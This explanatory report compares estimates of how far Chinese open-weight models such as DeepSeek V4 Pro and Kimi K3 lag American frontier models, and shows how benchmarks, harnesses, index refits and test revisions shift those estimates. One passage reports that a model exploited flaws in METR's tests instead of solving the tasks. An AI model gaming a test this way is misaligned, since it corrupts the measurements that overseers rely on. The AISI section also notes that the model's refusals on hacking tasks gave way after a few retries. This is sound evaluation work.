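The ends of the shortest bracket match the releases of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 37 and 49 days before Kimi K3. A small change in one score could have moved the bracket a long way. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model 57 points and describes it as comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5, released 84 days before Kimi K3, had scored just above it instead of just below, the lower end of the bracket would have been 2.8 months instead of 1.2.

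The trend distance on the same index is about twice as long because Kimi K3 did better than expected from earlier Chinese models. The bracket is the better guide if Moonshot and its Chinese rivals can keep that up, and the trend is better if they can't, but one release isn't enough to know which will happen.

The lead is longer when measured by ECI. Epoch AI had no official score for Kimi K3 yet, so scaling01 calculated one from early Epoch AI and Moonshot results and got 155.5. That score is between those of GPT-5.3 Codex (released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (released on 5 March). Because it is much closer to the older model's score, scaling01's central estimate is 5.3 months, at the top of the range set by the two release dates.

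Much of the disagreement between the indexes comes from what they measure. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 was strong in those areas, but on FrontierMath it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The shorter lag may well be the relevant one for someone who wants a coding assistant. The ECI is the better guide to general capability, although this score was preliminary.

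It was also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Using the scores in Epoch AI's May table and the "first date at least as high" rule, a model at the top of that interval would have been about three months behind, and a model at the bottom about seven. The bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months does not account for this uncertainty.

On the ECI, the trend distance of 6.1 months is only slightly longer than the bracket. thezvi observed in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line. The difference must then come from the American models near Kimi K3's level, which arrived a few weeks behind the American trend line.

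For the projection in the last row of the table, scaling01 took Claude Mythos Preview as the leader, with an estimated ECI of 161, and extended the Chinese trend until it reached that score. The extended trend reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after the model's limited release on 7 April 2026. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone reach it sooner, after 8.6 and 8.8 months. The intervals are wide, from 6.6 to 12.5 months for Z.ai, and they assume that the estimated score for Mythos Preview is correct.

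Those months are counted from the leader's release, so they include time that had already passed by July. From the announcement of Kimi K3, the national trend implied a wait of another 7.7 months, and Moonshot's own trend another 5.3. A headline that China was "eleven months behind" would have confused the full period with the remaining wait. It would also have presented a forecast as an observation, because the backward-looking lag on the same index was only about half as long.

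One forward-looking lag from that summer can now be measured. On the index that Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5 on 4 November, 148 days after that model came out. A Chinese developer therefore needed at most 4.9 months to match the best American model that was generally available when Kimi K3 appeared. This was quicker than scaling01's forecasts for a similar level on the ECI, but it doesn't refute them, because Raschka's figures come from Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3 had looked much closer to the frontier on that firm's main index from the start.

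## Why did estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag run from two to eight months?

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on 24 April 2026. Within three months, estimates of its lag behind the best closed models ranged from two to eight months. The estimates all concern the same model and release date, so the differences must come from how people tested it and how they converted the scores into months.

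DeepSeek made the first estimate in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), putting the lag at roughly three to six months. It found that V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A week later, CAISI published two more figures, one based on DeepSeek's scores and one on its own tests. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) added results on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's mid-2026 table has a score for V4 Pro but no lag, though you can calculate one from the scores and release dates.

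| Who measured | Tests | Comparison models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Standard reasoning benchmarks | Above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, just below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3–6 months |
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's scores | Benchmarks in DeepSeek's report | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| CAISI, from its own tests | Nine benchmarks in five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
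| AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 months or more (calculated from release dates) |
| Epoch AI | Index of more than 50 benchmarks | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 5–8.5 months (calculated from the table) |

Some commentators judged the lag without running tests. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), fellows Chris McGuire and Jessica Brandt both wrote that V4 was consistent with earlier estimates of a seven-month American lead. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, the gap "feels further" than DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months.

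### The two-month figure

CAISI inferred the two-month lag, which DeepSeek never claimed, from DeepSeek's scores. It read them as showing a model about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out 2.6 and 1.6 months before V4 Pro.

That reading is a little generous to V4 Pro. In DeepSeek's own table, Opus 4.6 scores higher than V4 Pro on 13 of the 21 benchmarks with results for both, and GPT-5.4 scores higher on 10 of 17, with one tie. Many of the margins are tiny, but a model slightly behind two-month-old rivals is more than two months behind. The release dates of the four models that DeepSeek named imply a lag of 2.1 to 4.4 months, so DeepSeek's own estimate was more cautious than it needed to be.

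DeepSeek's estimate also covers only reasoning, and no single lag could describe the model's results across different kinds of tasks. For agent tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model approached Opus 4.5, then five months old, in an internal evaluation. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, V4 Pro scored 57.9%, between Opus 4.6 (46.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (75.6%).

### CAISI's nine benchmarks

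CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and reported results on nine of them for V4 Pro, in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It ran the model on cloud GPUs at maximum reasoning effort, with DeepSeek's recommended settings. For agentic tasks, it used a simple scaffold in which the model reasons, uses a tool, looks at the result and repeats.

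The agents also had fixed budgets of weighted tokens, which count some kinds of token more than others. The budget was 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, and a million each for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI developed. In PortBench, which is not public, models rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges from a platform that Arizona State University runs.

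CAISI then fitted its item response model, weighting domains equally and benchmarks equally within each domain. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95% interval of just under ±30 points. On this scale, V4 Pro has a third of Opus 4.6's odds of solving a given task. The closest match to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8.5 months earlier. The trend lines CAISI fitted to the leading US and Chinese models were also about eight months apart.

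Equal weight for domains means very unequal weight for tests. ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, is the only abstract reasoning benchmark, so it counts for a fifth of the total. The three mathematics competitions have to share a fifth. In the simple model that CAISI uses, if two models take the same tasks, their capability estimates depend only on their weighted average scores. The averages therefore show where V4 Pro lost ground:

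| Benchmark | Weight | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Effect on V4 Pro's average, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 1/5 | 46% | 63% | −3.4 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 1/5 | 32% | 46% | −2.8 |
| PortBench (private) | 1/10 | 44% | 60% | −1.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 1/10 | 74% | 79% | −0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 1/10 | 90% | 91% | −0.1 |
| FrontierScience | 1/10 | 74% | 72% | +0.2 |
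| Three mathematics competitions | 1/5 | 96% | 94% | +0.5 |
| **Total** | 1 | 63% | 71% | −7.7 |

ARC-AGI-2, the hacking challenges and PortBench account for V4 Pro's whole deficit against Opus 4.6. On the other six tests, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 overall. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) attributes CAISI's large gap to the same three benchmarks, and the scores support that explanation.

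A model level with Opus 4.6 would have been 2.6 months behind, while V4 Pro, level with GPT-5, was 8.5 months behind. If progress between those two American models was steady, the 7.7 points equal about six months, or three-quarters of a month each. At that rate, ARC-AGI-2 accounts for about 2.6 months of the difference, the hacking challenges for 2.2 and PortBench for 1.2.

### AISI's short tasks and long attacks

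AISI tested only hacking, in two quite different ways. Its narrow tasks each call for a particular skill, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from the finished product) or breaking cryptography. It used 70 of them:

- 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience
- 25 for people with about one to three years in security
- 19 for people with three to ten years
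- 8 for experts with more than ten years

AISI gave each model five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and compared the average success rates. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. V4 Pro sometimes refused to help, mostly with reverse engineering, but a few repeat attempts got around the refusals. The token limit probably doesn't explain the result, because the comparison models stayed the same when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

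V4 Pro did worse in AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI gave each model 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens and compared the average number of steps completed. V4 Pro completed fewer steps than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier.

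AISI didn't give a figure for that lag. But Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best hacking model even when it was new, so the frontier must have passed V4 Pro's level by then, which makes the lag on this range at least seven months. AISI's headline estimate of "4 to 7 months", which covers V4 Pro and the newer GLM-5.2, fits V4 Pro's results on narrow tasks much better than its results on long attacks.

AISI points out that the ranges are weaker evidence because there are only a few of them. When a model gets stuck, the step count also doesn't show whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

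The same token limit also costs different amounts with different models. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so the price of one Opus 4.5 run would have covered about 70 runs with V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget might therefore find V4 Pro less far behind than AISI did.

AISI's estimate of a five-month lag is compatible with CAISI's low hacking score for V4 Pro, because the model can be level with Opus 4.5 and still be well below Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks later.

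### One score, two lags

Epoch AI's table shows how much the estimated lag depends on the rule for matching models, because the tests and scores stay the same and only the rule changes.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Months before V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.8 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 5.2 |
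| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.6 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.7 | – |

If the lag is measured from the first date an American model scored at least as high as V4 Pro, the comparison is with GPT-5, which scored 0.3 points higher, and the lag is 8.5 months. If scores within one point count as equal, as in Epoch AI's comparison of China and the United States, V4 Pro also matches GPT-5 Pro. The lag is then measured from the date Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 Pro, which gives 5.2 months. The American models with the closest scores are GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, each about 0.1 points away, and measuring from their releases gives 5.3 and 5.0 months.

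The matching rule alone can move the estimate by three and a half months, more than half the gap between the lowest and highest figures for V4 Pro. The frontier hardly rose between August and November 2025, and V4 Pro's score falls on that plateau, so a tiny difference in score determines whether the lag is measured from August or November.

It also affects how to read CAISI's result. "Similar to GPT-5" sounds like eight months, but on Epoch AI's index the same description would fit Opus 4.5. CAISI didn't publish scores for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1 alongside V4 Pro's, so its nine benchmarks may or may not separate those models from GPT-5. The eight months between its trend lines don't depend on that single match, which makes them a better basis for its estimate, although they describe the two countries more than V4 Pro itself. (In Epoch AI's table, V4 Pro wasn't even the best Chinese model that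 week. Kimi K2.6, four days older, scored 151.4.)

V4 Pro's 90% interval on the ECI runs from 146.9 to 156.9. Taken at face value, that would put the lag anywhere from under two months to about a year, which covers every estimate in this section. The true uncertainty in the lag is smaller because much of the uncertainty in the scores is probably common to all the models. Even GPT-5, which Epoch AI fixes at 150, has an interval from 147.3 to 156.3. A proper test would compare V4 Pro with each rival inside the same bootstrap samples, but the published intervals don't allow that. Epoch AI's data had no ECI score for V4 Pro when it compared open and closed models in May.

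### What the harness explains

*DeepSeek-V4* and CAISI both report results for GPQA Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified, so their scores on those two benchmarks can be compared directly to see the effect of the harness.

| Benchmark and source | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, *DeepSeek-V4* | 90.1% | 91.3% | 1.2 points |
| GPQA Diamond, CAISI | 90% | 91% | 1 point |
| SWE-Bench Verified, *DeepSeek-V4* | 80.6% | 80.8% | 0.2 points |
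| SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI | 74% | 79% | 5 points |

GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions, so the harness matters little, and different testers' results agree. On SWE-Bench Verified, both models scored lower in CAISI's tests, V4 Pro by 6.6 points and Opus 4.6 by only 1.8. DeepSeek had tested V4 Pro with its own scaffold, which allowed up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens. CAISI acknowledges that it tends to get lower scores than other testers on this benchmark and suspects that its prompts, scaffold and token budget are the cause.

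The extra 4.8-point gap adds less than half a month to CAISI's estimate of the lag, because the benchmark has only a tenth of the weight in its average. If the harness lowered V4 Pro's scores equally on PortBench and the hacking challenges, it would explain about a month and a half of the eight-month lag. That is a guess, since CAISI ran those tests with only one harness.

Brand and Lambert think CAISI and Epoch AI both use setups that are too simple. They would test each model in the coding tools it trained with, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and with prompts written for that model. They cite Bun, a large program that AI helped port from one programming language to another with a million changed lines, although benchmarks make such work look impossible. This is a good argument that simple harnesses underrate AI agents in general, but better harnesses would help closed models too, so the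 lag could grow or shrink. Brand believes open models are closer to the closed ones in real performance, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

### Private questions or different skills?

By the earlier conversion, the two tests with non-public questions, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, contributed almost four months to CAISI's estimate. A plausible explanation is that V4 Pro was trained on public benchmarks, or on tasks very like them, and did worse on unfamiliar questions.

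That may be part of the reason. *How far behind are open models?*, the threshold study of open-weight models, found much longer lags on private benchmarks than on public ones, a split similar to the one between CAISI and DeepSeek. But private benchmarks also tend to test different things. For example, all three of the study's reasoning benchmarks are private, so a weakness in reasoning would look the same as a weakness on unseen questions.

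CAISI's results have this problem too. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 on the private PortBench, but the two benchmarks also had different tasks and token budgets. SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing problems in existing software, while PortBench involves rewriting a tool in another language. V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on the hacking challenges, which come from an existing teaching platform, so keeping a benchmark private can't be the only cause of a large gap. But V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the seven CAISI benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out of its report.

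For these reasons, nobody can tell how much of the roughly six months that came from ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking challenges is due to unseen questions, harder skills or the harness. To separate these causes, testers would have to use more than one harness to run a benchmark with public and private halves of equal difficulty.

A low score on a private test doesn't always mean a long lag. In the comments on *How far behind are open models?*, one reader suggested that an official ARC-AGI-2 score of 40% or 52% would match V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are about five months older, and someone replying for the study agreed. CAISI's score of 46% falls between those two. V4 Pro was 17 points below Opus 4.6 on this benchmark mostly because closed models had improved at it so quickly over the winter.

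### Objections to CAISI

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raised the suspicion that CAISI, a US government body, has a political agenda. The article also noted that CAISI's chart shows a growing gap between the US and China, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant one. The suspicion is reasonable, because the size of the US lead matters to American policy. At the Council on Foreign Relations, for example, McGuire used V4's lag as evidence that US export controls on chips were working.

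CAISI's advance commitment to its benchmarks is a fairly good answer to the suspicion of cherry-picking, because it could not have run twenty tests and kept the nine that made a Chinese model look worst. It could still have started with a suite that favors American models, but V4 Pro's good results in mathematics and science count against that. One chart in CAISI's evaluation gives a slanted impression because it shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside only the CAISI benchmarks where V4 Pro lagged, but the eight-month estimate uses all nine.

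Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and when the evaluation came out, CAISI had not yet published the detailed description it had promised. But even if V4 Pro had matched Opus 4.6 on PortBench, the rough conversion above would still put it a little over seven months behind.

Brand and Lambert also criticized how CAISI scored two of the other tests. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averaged scores across tasks instead of using the official method. That seems harmless, because it also lowered the American models' scores. A reader of *How far behind are open models?* put the official results at about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, each about six points above CAISI's figure.

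The hacking score is a more serious weakness. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges and used the item response model to fill in the rest, so the 32% is partly a prediction. Yet V4 Pro's overall interval is no wider than GPT-5.5's. A later report by CAISI and its British counterpart, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), estimates Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from just one benchmark and gives it a larger interval than the other models for this reason.

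A hostile or careless tester could also make an open-weight model look bad by running it badly. CAISI checked for this by repeating DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond test and got 90%, close to DeepSeek's 90.1%, so a faulty installation is unlikely. The match is much weaker evidence that the agent tests were run well, because in those V4 Pro had to work through CAISI's scaffold and within CAISI's token budget.

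Epoch AI, a private institute whose index draws on more than 50 benchmarks, also puts V4 Pro level with GPT-5. This is the best evidence that CAISI's result isn't just a product of national interest. Some of the scores in Epoch's index come from developers, but that should help DeepSeek if anything. Whether V4 Pro's lag is five months or eight depends mostly on which of several equally good American models one compares it with.

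## How far do test conditions and changes to the test move the gap?

By a rough guess, CAISI's harness accounted for about a month and a half of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag. The choice of harness affects comparisons between any two developers in the same way. Tests also change from year to year, so a gap can widen or close without any new release.

### Scaffolds and hosts

A test condition moves the gap between two models only if it affects their scores differently. If a poorly designed harness lowers both scores by five points, the gap stays the same.

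Test conditions can have large effects on agent benchmarks. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Suppose these are percentage points and both models score 70% with their best scaffolds. GPT-5 will lead by 15 points if it runs in its best scaffold and Kimi runs in its worst, while Kimi will lead by 11 points if it gets its best scaffold and GPT-5 gets its worst. A developer can move towards one of these extremes without cheating, by tuning a scaffold for its own model and running rival models in a generic one.

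Testing every model with the same basic scaffold avoids special treatment, but the measured gap may still be wrong. Scaffolds matter more for weaker models, so a basic one may exaggerate how far a weak model is behind a strong one. Epoch AI thinks a standard scaffold is usually good enough for comparing models, but that measuring what the best models can do requires products such as Claude Code.

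Open-weight models' scores also depend on how well outside companies host the models. Epoch AI ran five of these models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, and each model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short or rejected requests. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

Hosts were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, a newer model, than the established Qwen3. Outside testers want results as soon as a model comes out, which is when hosts have had the least time to fix their bugs. An open-weight model may therefore look further behind in its first week than in its second month, although its weights are the same. (The experiment probably overstates the effect on published scores, because Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers. It normally clears such errors before it publishes a score.)

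### Where developers and outside testers agree

On simple question-and-answer tests, developers' own scores match independent results fairly well. Epoch AI compared its GPQA Diamond results for eight developers' models with the scores the developers had reported or, in Mistral's case, endorsed. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

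This is good evidence against large exaggerations, but the test could easily have missed small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a single developer's score could have been about four points too high without failing the test. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch AI's. The average difference across all seven was 1.1 points, which could still be chance given those standard errors.

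The agreement doesn't carry over to harder tests with tools. OpenAI got 32% on FrontierMath with o3-mini, while Epoch AI got 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI suggested much the same possible explanations as for o3. Even on GPQA Diamond, one open model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80% when Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings. The test has only 198 questions, so that much variation can be noise.

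### Converting an error into months

An error in a score matters more on some benchmarks than on others. It converts into months in the same way as a score gap:

error in months = score difference / points gained per month

FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark for agents, makes a good current example. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these scores:

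| Model | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.3% |

Anthropic's score rose 13.6 points between Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, or about 6 points a month. At that rate, Astra's deficit of 4.4 points equals about three weeks of progress, and Carbon's deficit of 8.7 points equals about six weeks. If changing the scaffold could move a score here by 11 points, as it did for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, the error would be 1.8 months, enough to put any of the three newest models first.

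The rate comes from only two scores by one developer, so the estimates in months are rough. Astra had also been available for more than nine weeks when Fable 5.2 was released, so its age alone could explain a three-week deficit.

METR's measure of task length, which it calls the time horizon, needs a different conversion because it grows by doubling:

lag in months = log₂(ratio of the two horizons) × doubling time in months

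METR (2026) moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to a public framework called Inspect, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Horizons on those tasks doubled every 165 days. At that rate, o3 was 2 months behind Sonnet 4.5 in Vivaria and 5.8 months behind in Inspect.

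Much of that difference is probably noise. METR did find that o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, but on its next set of tasks o3's horizon was almost the same in both, at 116 and 119 minutes. Still, a reader with only one of the two results could not have known that the other was almost four months away.

How testers score a run can matter even more than the software. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the task. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raised the estimated horizon more than twentyfold, and METR doesn't regard either figure as a robust measurement.

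### Which results developers publish

Harness differences affect a comparison between two developers only when both report the same benchmark. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in a single release. A few, such as GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, were used by many developers.

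The percentages count each benchmark once, however often developers cite it, so they may understate how much two typical announcements have in common. The study also left out model cards, the longer documents developers publish about their models, which may contain some of the missing scores. But the announcements are what most people see, and developers choose what goes in them.

Choosing which benchmarks to report can make two equally good developers each appear to lead. Suppose both run the same 20 benchmarks, and the difference between their scores varies around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. If each reports only the five benchmarks on which it did best against the other, each will show a lead of about 3.6 points on average. At 6 points a month, that is more than two weeks of progress.

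A developer can also choose among versions of its model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Developers with this kind of access could keep the results they liked and withdraw the rest. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a typical error of 3 points, the best score will be about 6 points too high on average. Selection does not inflate the score of a rival that enters only one variant. Variants usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's advantage is real, but its score still tends to be too high.

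Epoch AI's index includes some scores reported by developers, which Epoch AI acknowledges may be cherry-picked. The index also includes scores from Epoch AI's own tests and from independent leaderboards, which report results however they turn out. This should reduce the bias, but it can't remove it for a model that few outsiders have tested.

### Models that outside testers reach late

Independent testers get to different developers' models after different delays. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has the dates on which METR added its results. Comparing them with release dates gives the delays:

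| Model | Developer | Release date | Delay before METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 September 2025 | 1 day |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 77 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 55 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | 15 days |
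| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 55 days |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 36 days |

Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no result as of the log's May 2026 update. METR warns that it has limited capacity and that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models.

A testing delay has the same effect on a comparison as a late release until the result arrives. On 1 April 2026, METR's chart included Anthropic's February model, but Google's newest entry was Gemini 3 Pro from November, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro had been on sale for six weeks. Comparing the two companies on the chart that day meant comparing models released 79 days apart. Testing the missing model later corrects the chart, but if METR skips a model, its result is permanently missing from the developer's record.

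Part of the difference comes from early access. For example, METR (2025) evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it, and could publish a horizon in the month of release. When METR starts from scratch, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. For an open-weight model, METR must also find a host that runs it correctly and agrees not to keep the private tasks.

### How a refit erased Google's lead

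Even when every model has been tested, old scores can change. When Epoch AI refits its index, a new result for a rival model can change the score of a model that has no new data.

Two of its tables show this. The first came with its study of open-weight models, which ran to 28 May 2026. The second came with an analysis of how long each model had led, which Mantell and Stewart announced on 8 July. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

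| Model | Release date in 2026 | May table | Mid-2026 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.3 (152.4–163.1) | 155.6 (152.3–163.1) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 155.9 (153.1–164.2) | 155.9 (153.8–164.1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 (154.4–164.9) | 155.1 (152.5–163.0) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 (155.8–167.5) | 161.3 (158.4–170.3) |

In the May table, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than every model released before it, so Google led for two weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. None of the models had changed by the mid-2026 table, but in that table Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were both already out when it was released, so Google never led.

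The intervals are about 10 points wide and overlap almost completely, so neither table was good evidence of who led in late February. Both are best read as showing that three companies were about level.

The refit had a larger effect on a gap that had looked reliable. On 28 May, OpenAI's best model was GPT-5.5 Pro and Google's was Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro led by 2.7 points in the first table and 6.2 in the second, because its score rose while Gemini's fell. At 14 points a year, Google's deficit grew from 2.3 months to 5.3.

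It is hard to tell what caused these shifts, because new models entered the data between the two tables and Epoch AI also replaced FrontierMath, one of its benchmarks, with a corrected version. Epoch AI says that refits rarely change the ranking significantly. That is fair for models whose scores are far apart, but the leaders' scores are usually close. The frontier rises by less than 2 points in the seven weeks that a typical leader stays on top, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost that much in one refit.

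A comparison should therefore take both scores from the same table and give the table's date. Readers can then tell later whether the models or the estimate changed, though the gap may still be wrong.

### When testers correct the questions

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes in the benchmark's 12 June 2026 version. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Of the 50 original problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

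Scores rose, and the ranking stayed much the same. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. Those figures come from different reports, so the comparison is rough, and the corrections may not explain the whole increase. If the 19 faulty problems were impossible to get right and GPT-5.5 could solve 72.5% of the other 31, it should have scored about 45% on the old version. The 10-point gap between that and its reported 35% could come from different settings or from chance, since Tier 4 is so small.

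Faulty questions also shrink the gap between models' scores. If two models can solve 80% and 60% of the problems but 38% of the answer key is wrong, they score 49.6% and 37.2%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 12.4. The monthly rate of progress shrinks in the same proportion, so the lag in months is still right if the gap and the rate both come from the faulty version. Dividing a gap on the corrected version by a rate from the faulty one would make the lag 1.6 times too long in this example.

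Comparing an old score with a new one is even more misleading. A developer whose latest model has only a FrontierMath score from before June could look far behind just because the model was graded against a faulty answer key.

### METR's new tasks and AISI's old ones

METR revised its time-horizon measure in January 2026, which changed the record of past results across the field. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

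| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On METR's new task suite, older models' results fell and newer models' results rose. This made progress since 2023 look faster, cutting the doubling time from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the new suite is better overall.

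The revision also changed the gap between developers' models. Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones. At each version's own doubling time, those ratios put GPT-5 behind by 5.8 months before the revision and 2.5 months after it. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 came out 3.6 months after GPT-5, so it looked better than steady progress would predict on the old tasks and worse on the new ones. The uncertainty intervals in both versions are too wide to support either conclusion.

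METR recalculated results for only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed a different harness, and some had been too far from the frontier to matter for the trend. Retesting old models is the natural way to connect two versions of a test, but it is only possible while those models are still available.

AISI took the opposite approach, using only 70 of its 96 hacking tasks so that it could compare the results with its earlier ones. This avoids the kind of jump seen in METR's trend, but it leaves too few hard tasks, and a suite that never grows will run out of them. AISI's choice is better for studying how a lag changes over time, as long as the top models still fail some of the tasks. The choice is easier to defend because AISI's check on the full suite matched the same models.

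### What happens near the top of a test

A benchmark saturates when the best models get nearly everything right. Scores then rise slowly even if the models keep improving, so a small error is worth more months. The size of this effect follows from the ECI formula, σ(α(C − D)). If p is the current score as a fraction, one more ECI point adds about αp(1 − p) to it. With the frontier rising 14 ECI points a year,

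percentage points gained per month = 100 × αp(1 − p) × 14/12

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. The table applies this to a 3-point error on ARC-AGI and WeirdML, whose slopes are 0.21 and 0.08.

| Current score | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 months | 1.3 months |
| 80% | 0.8 months | 2.0 months |
| 90% | 1.4 months | 3.6 months |

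The same 3-point gap can represent two weeks of progress or more than three months, depending on the benchmark and how high scores on it have already risen. A benchmark whose scores rise quickly separates models more clearly, but models also approach its maximum score sooner.

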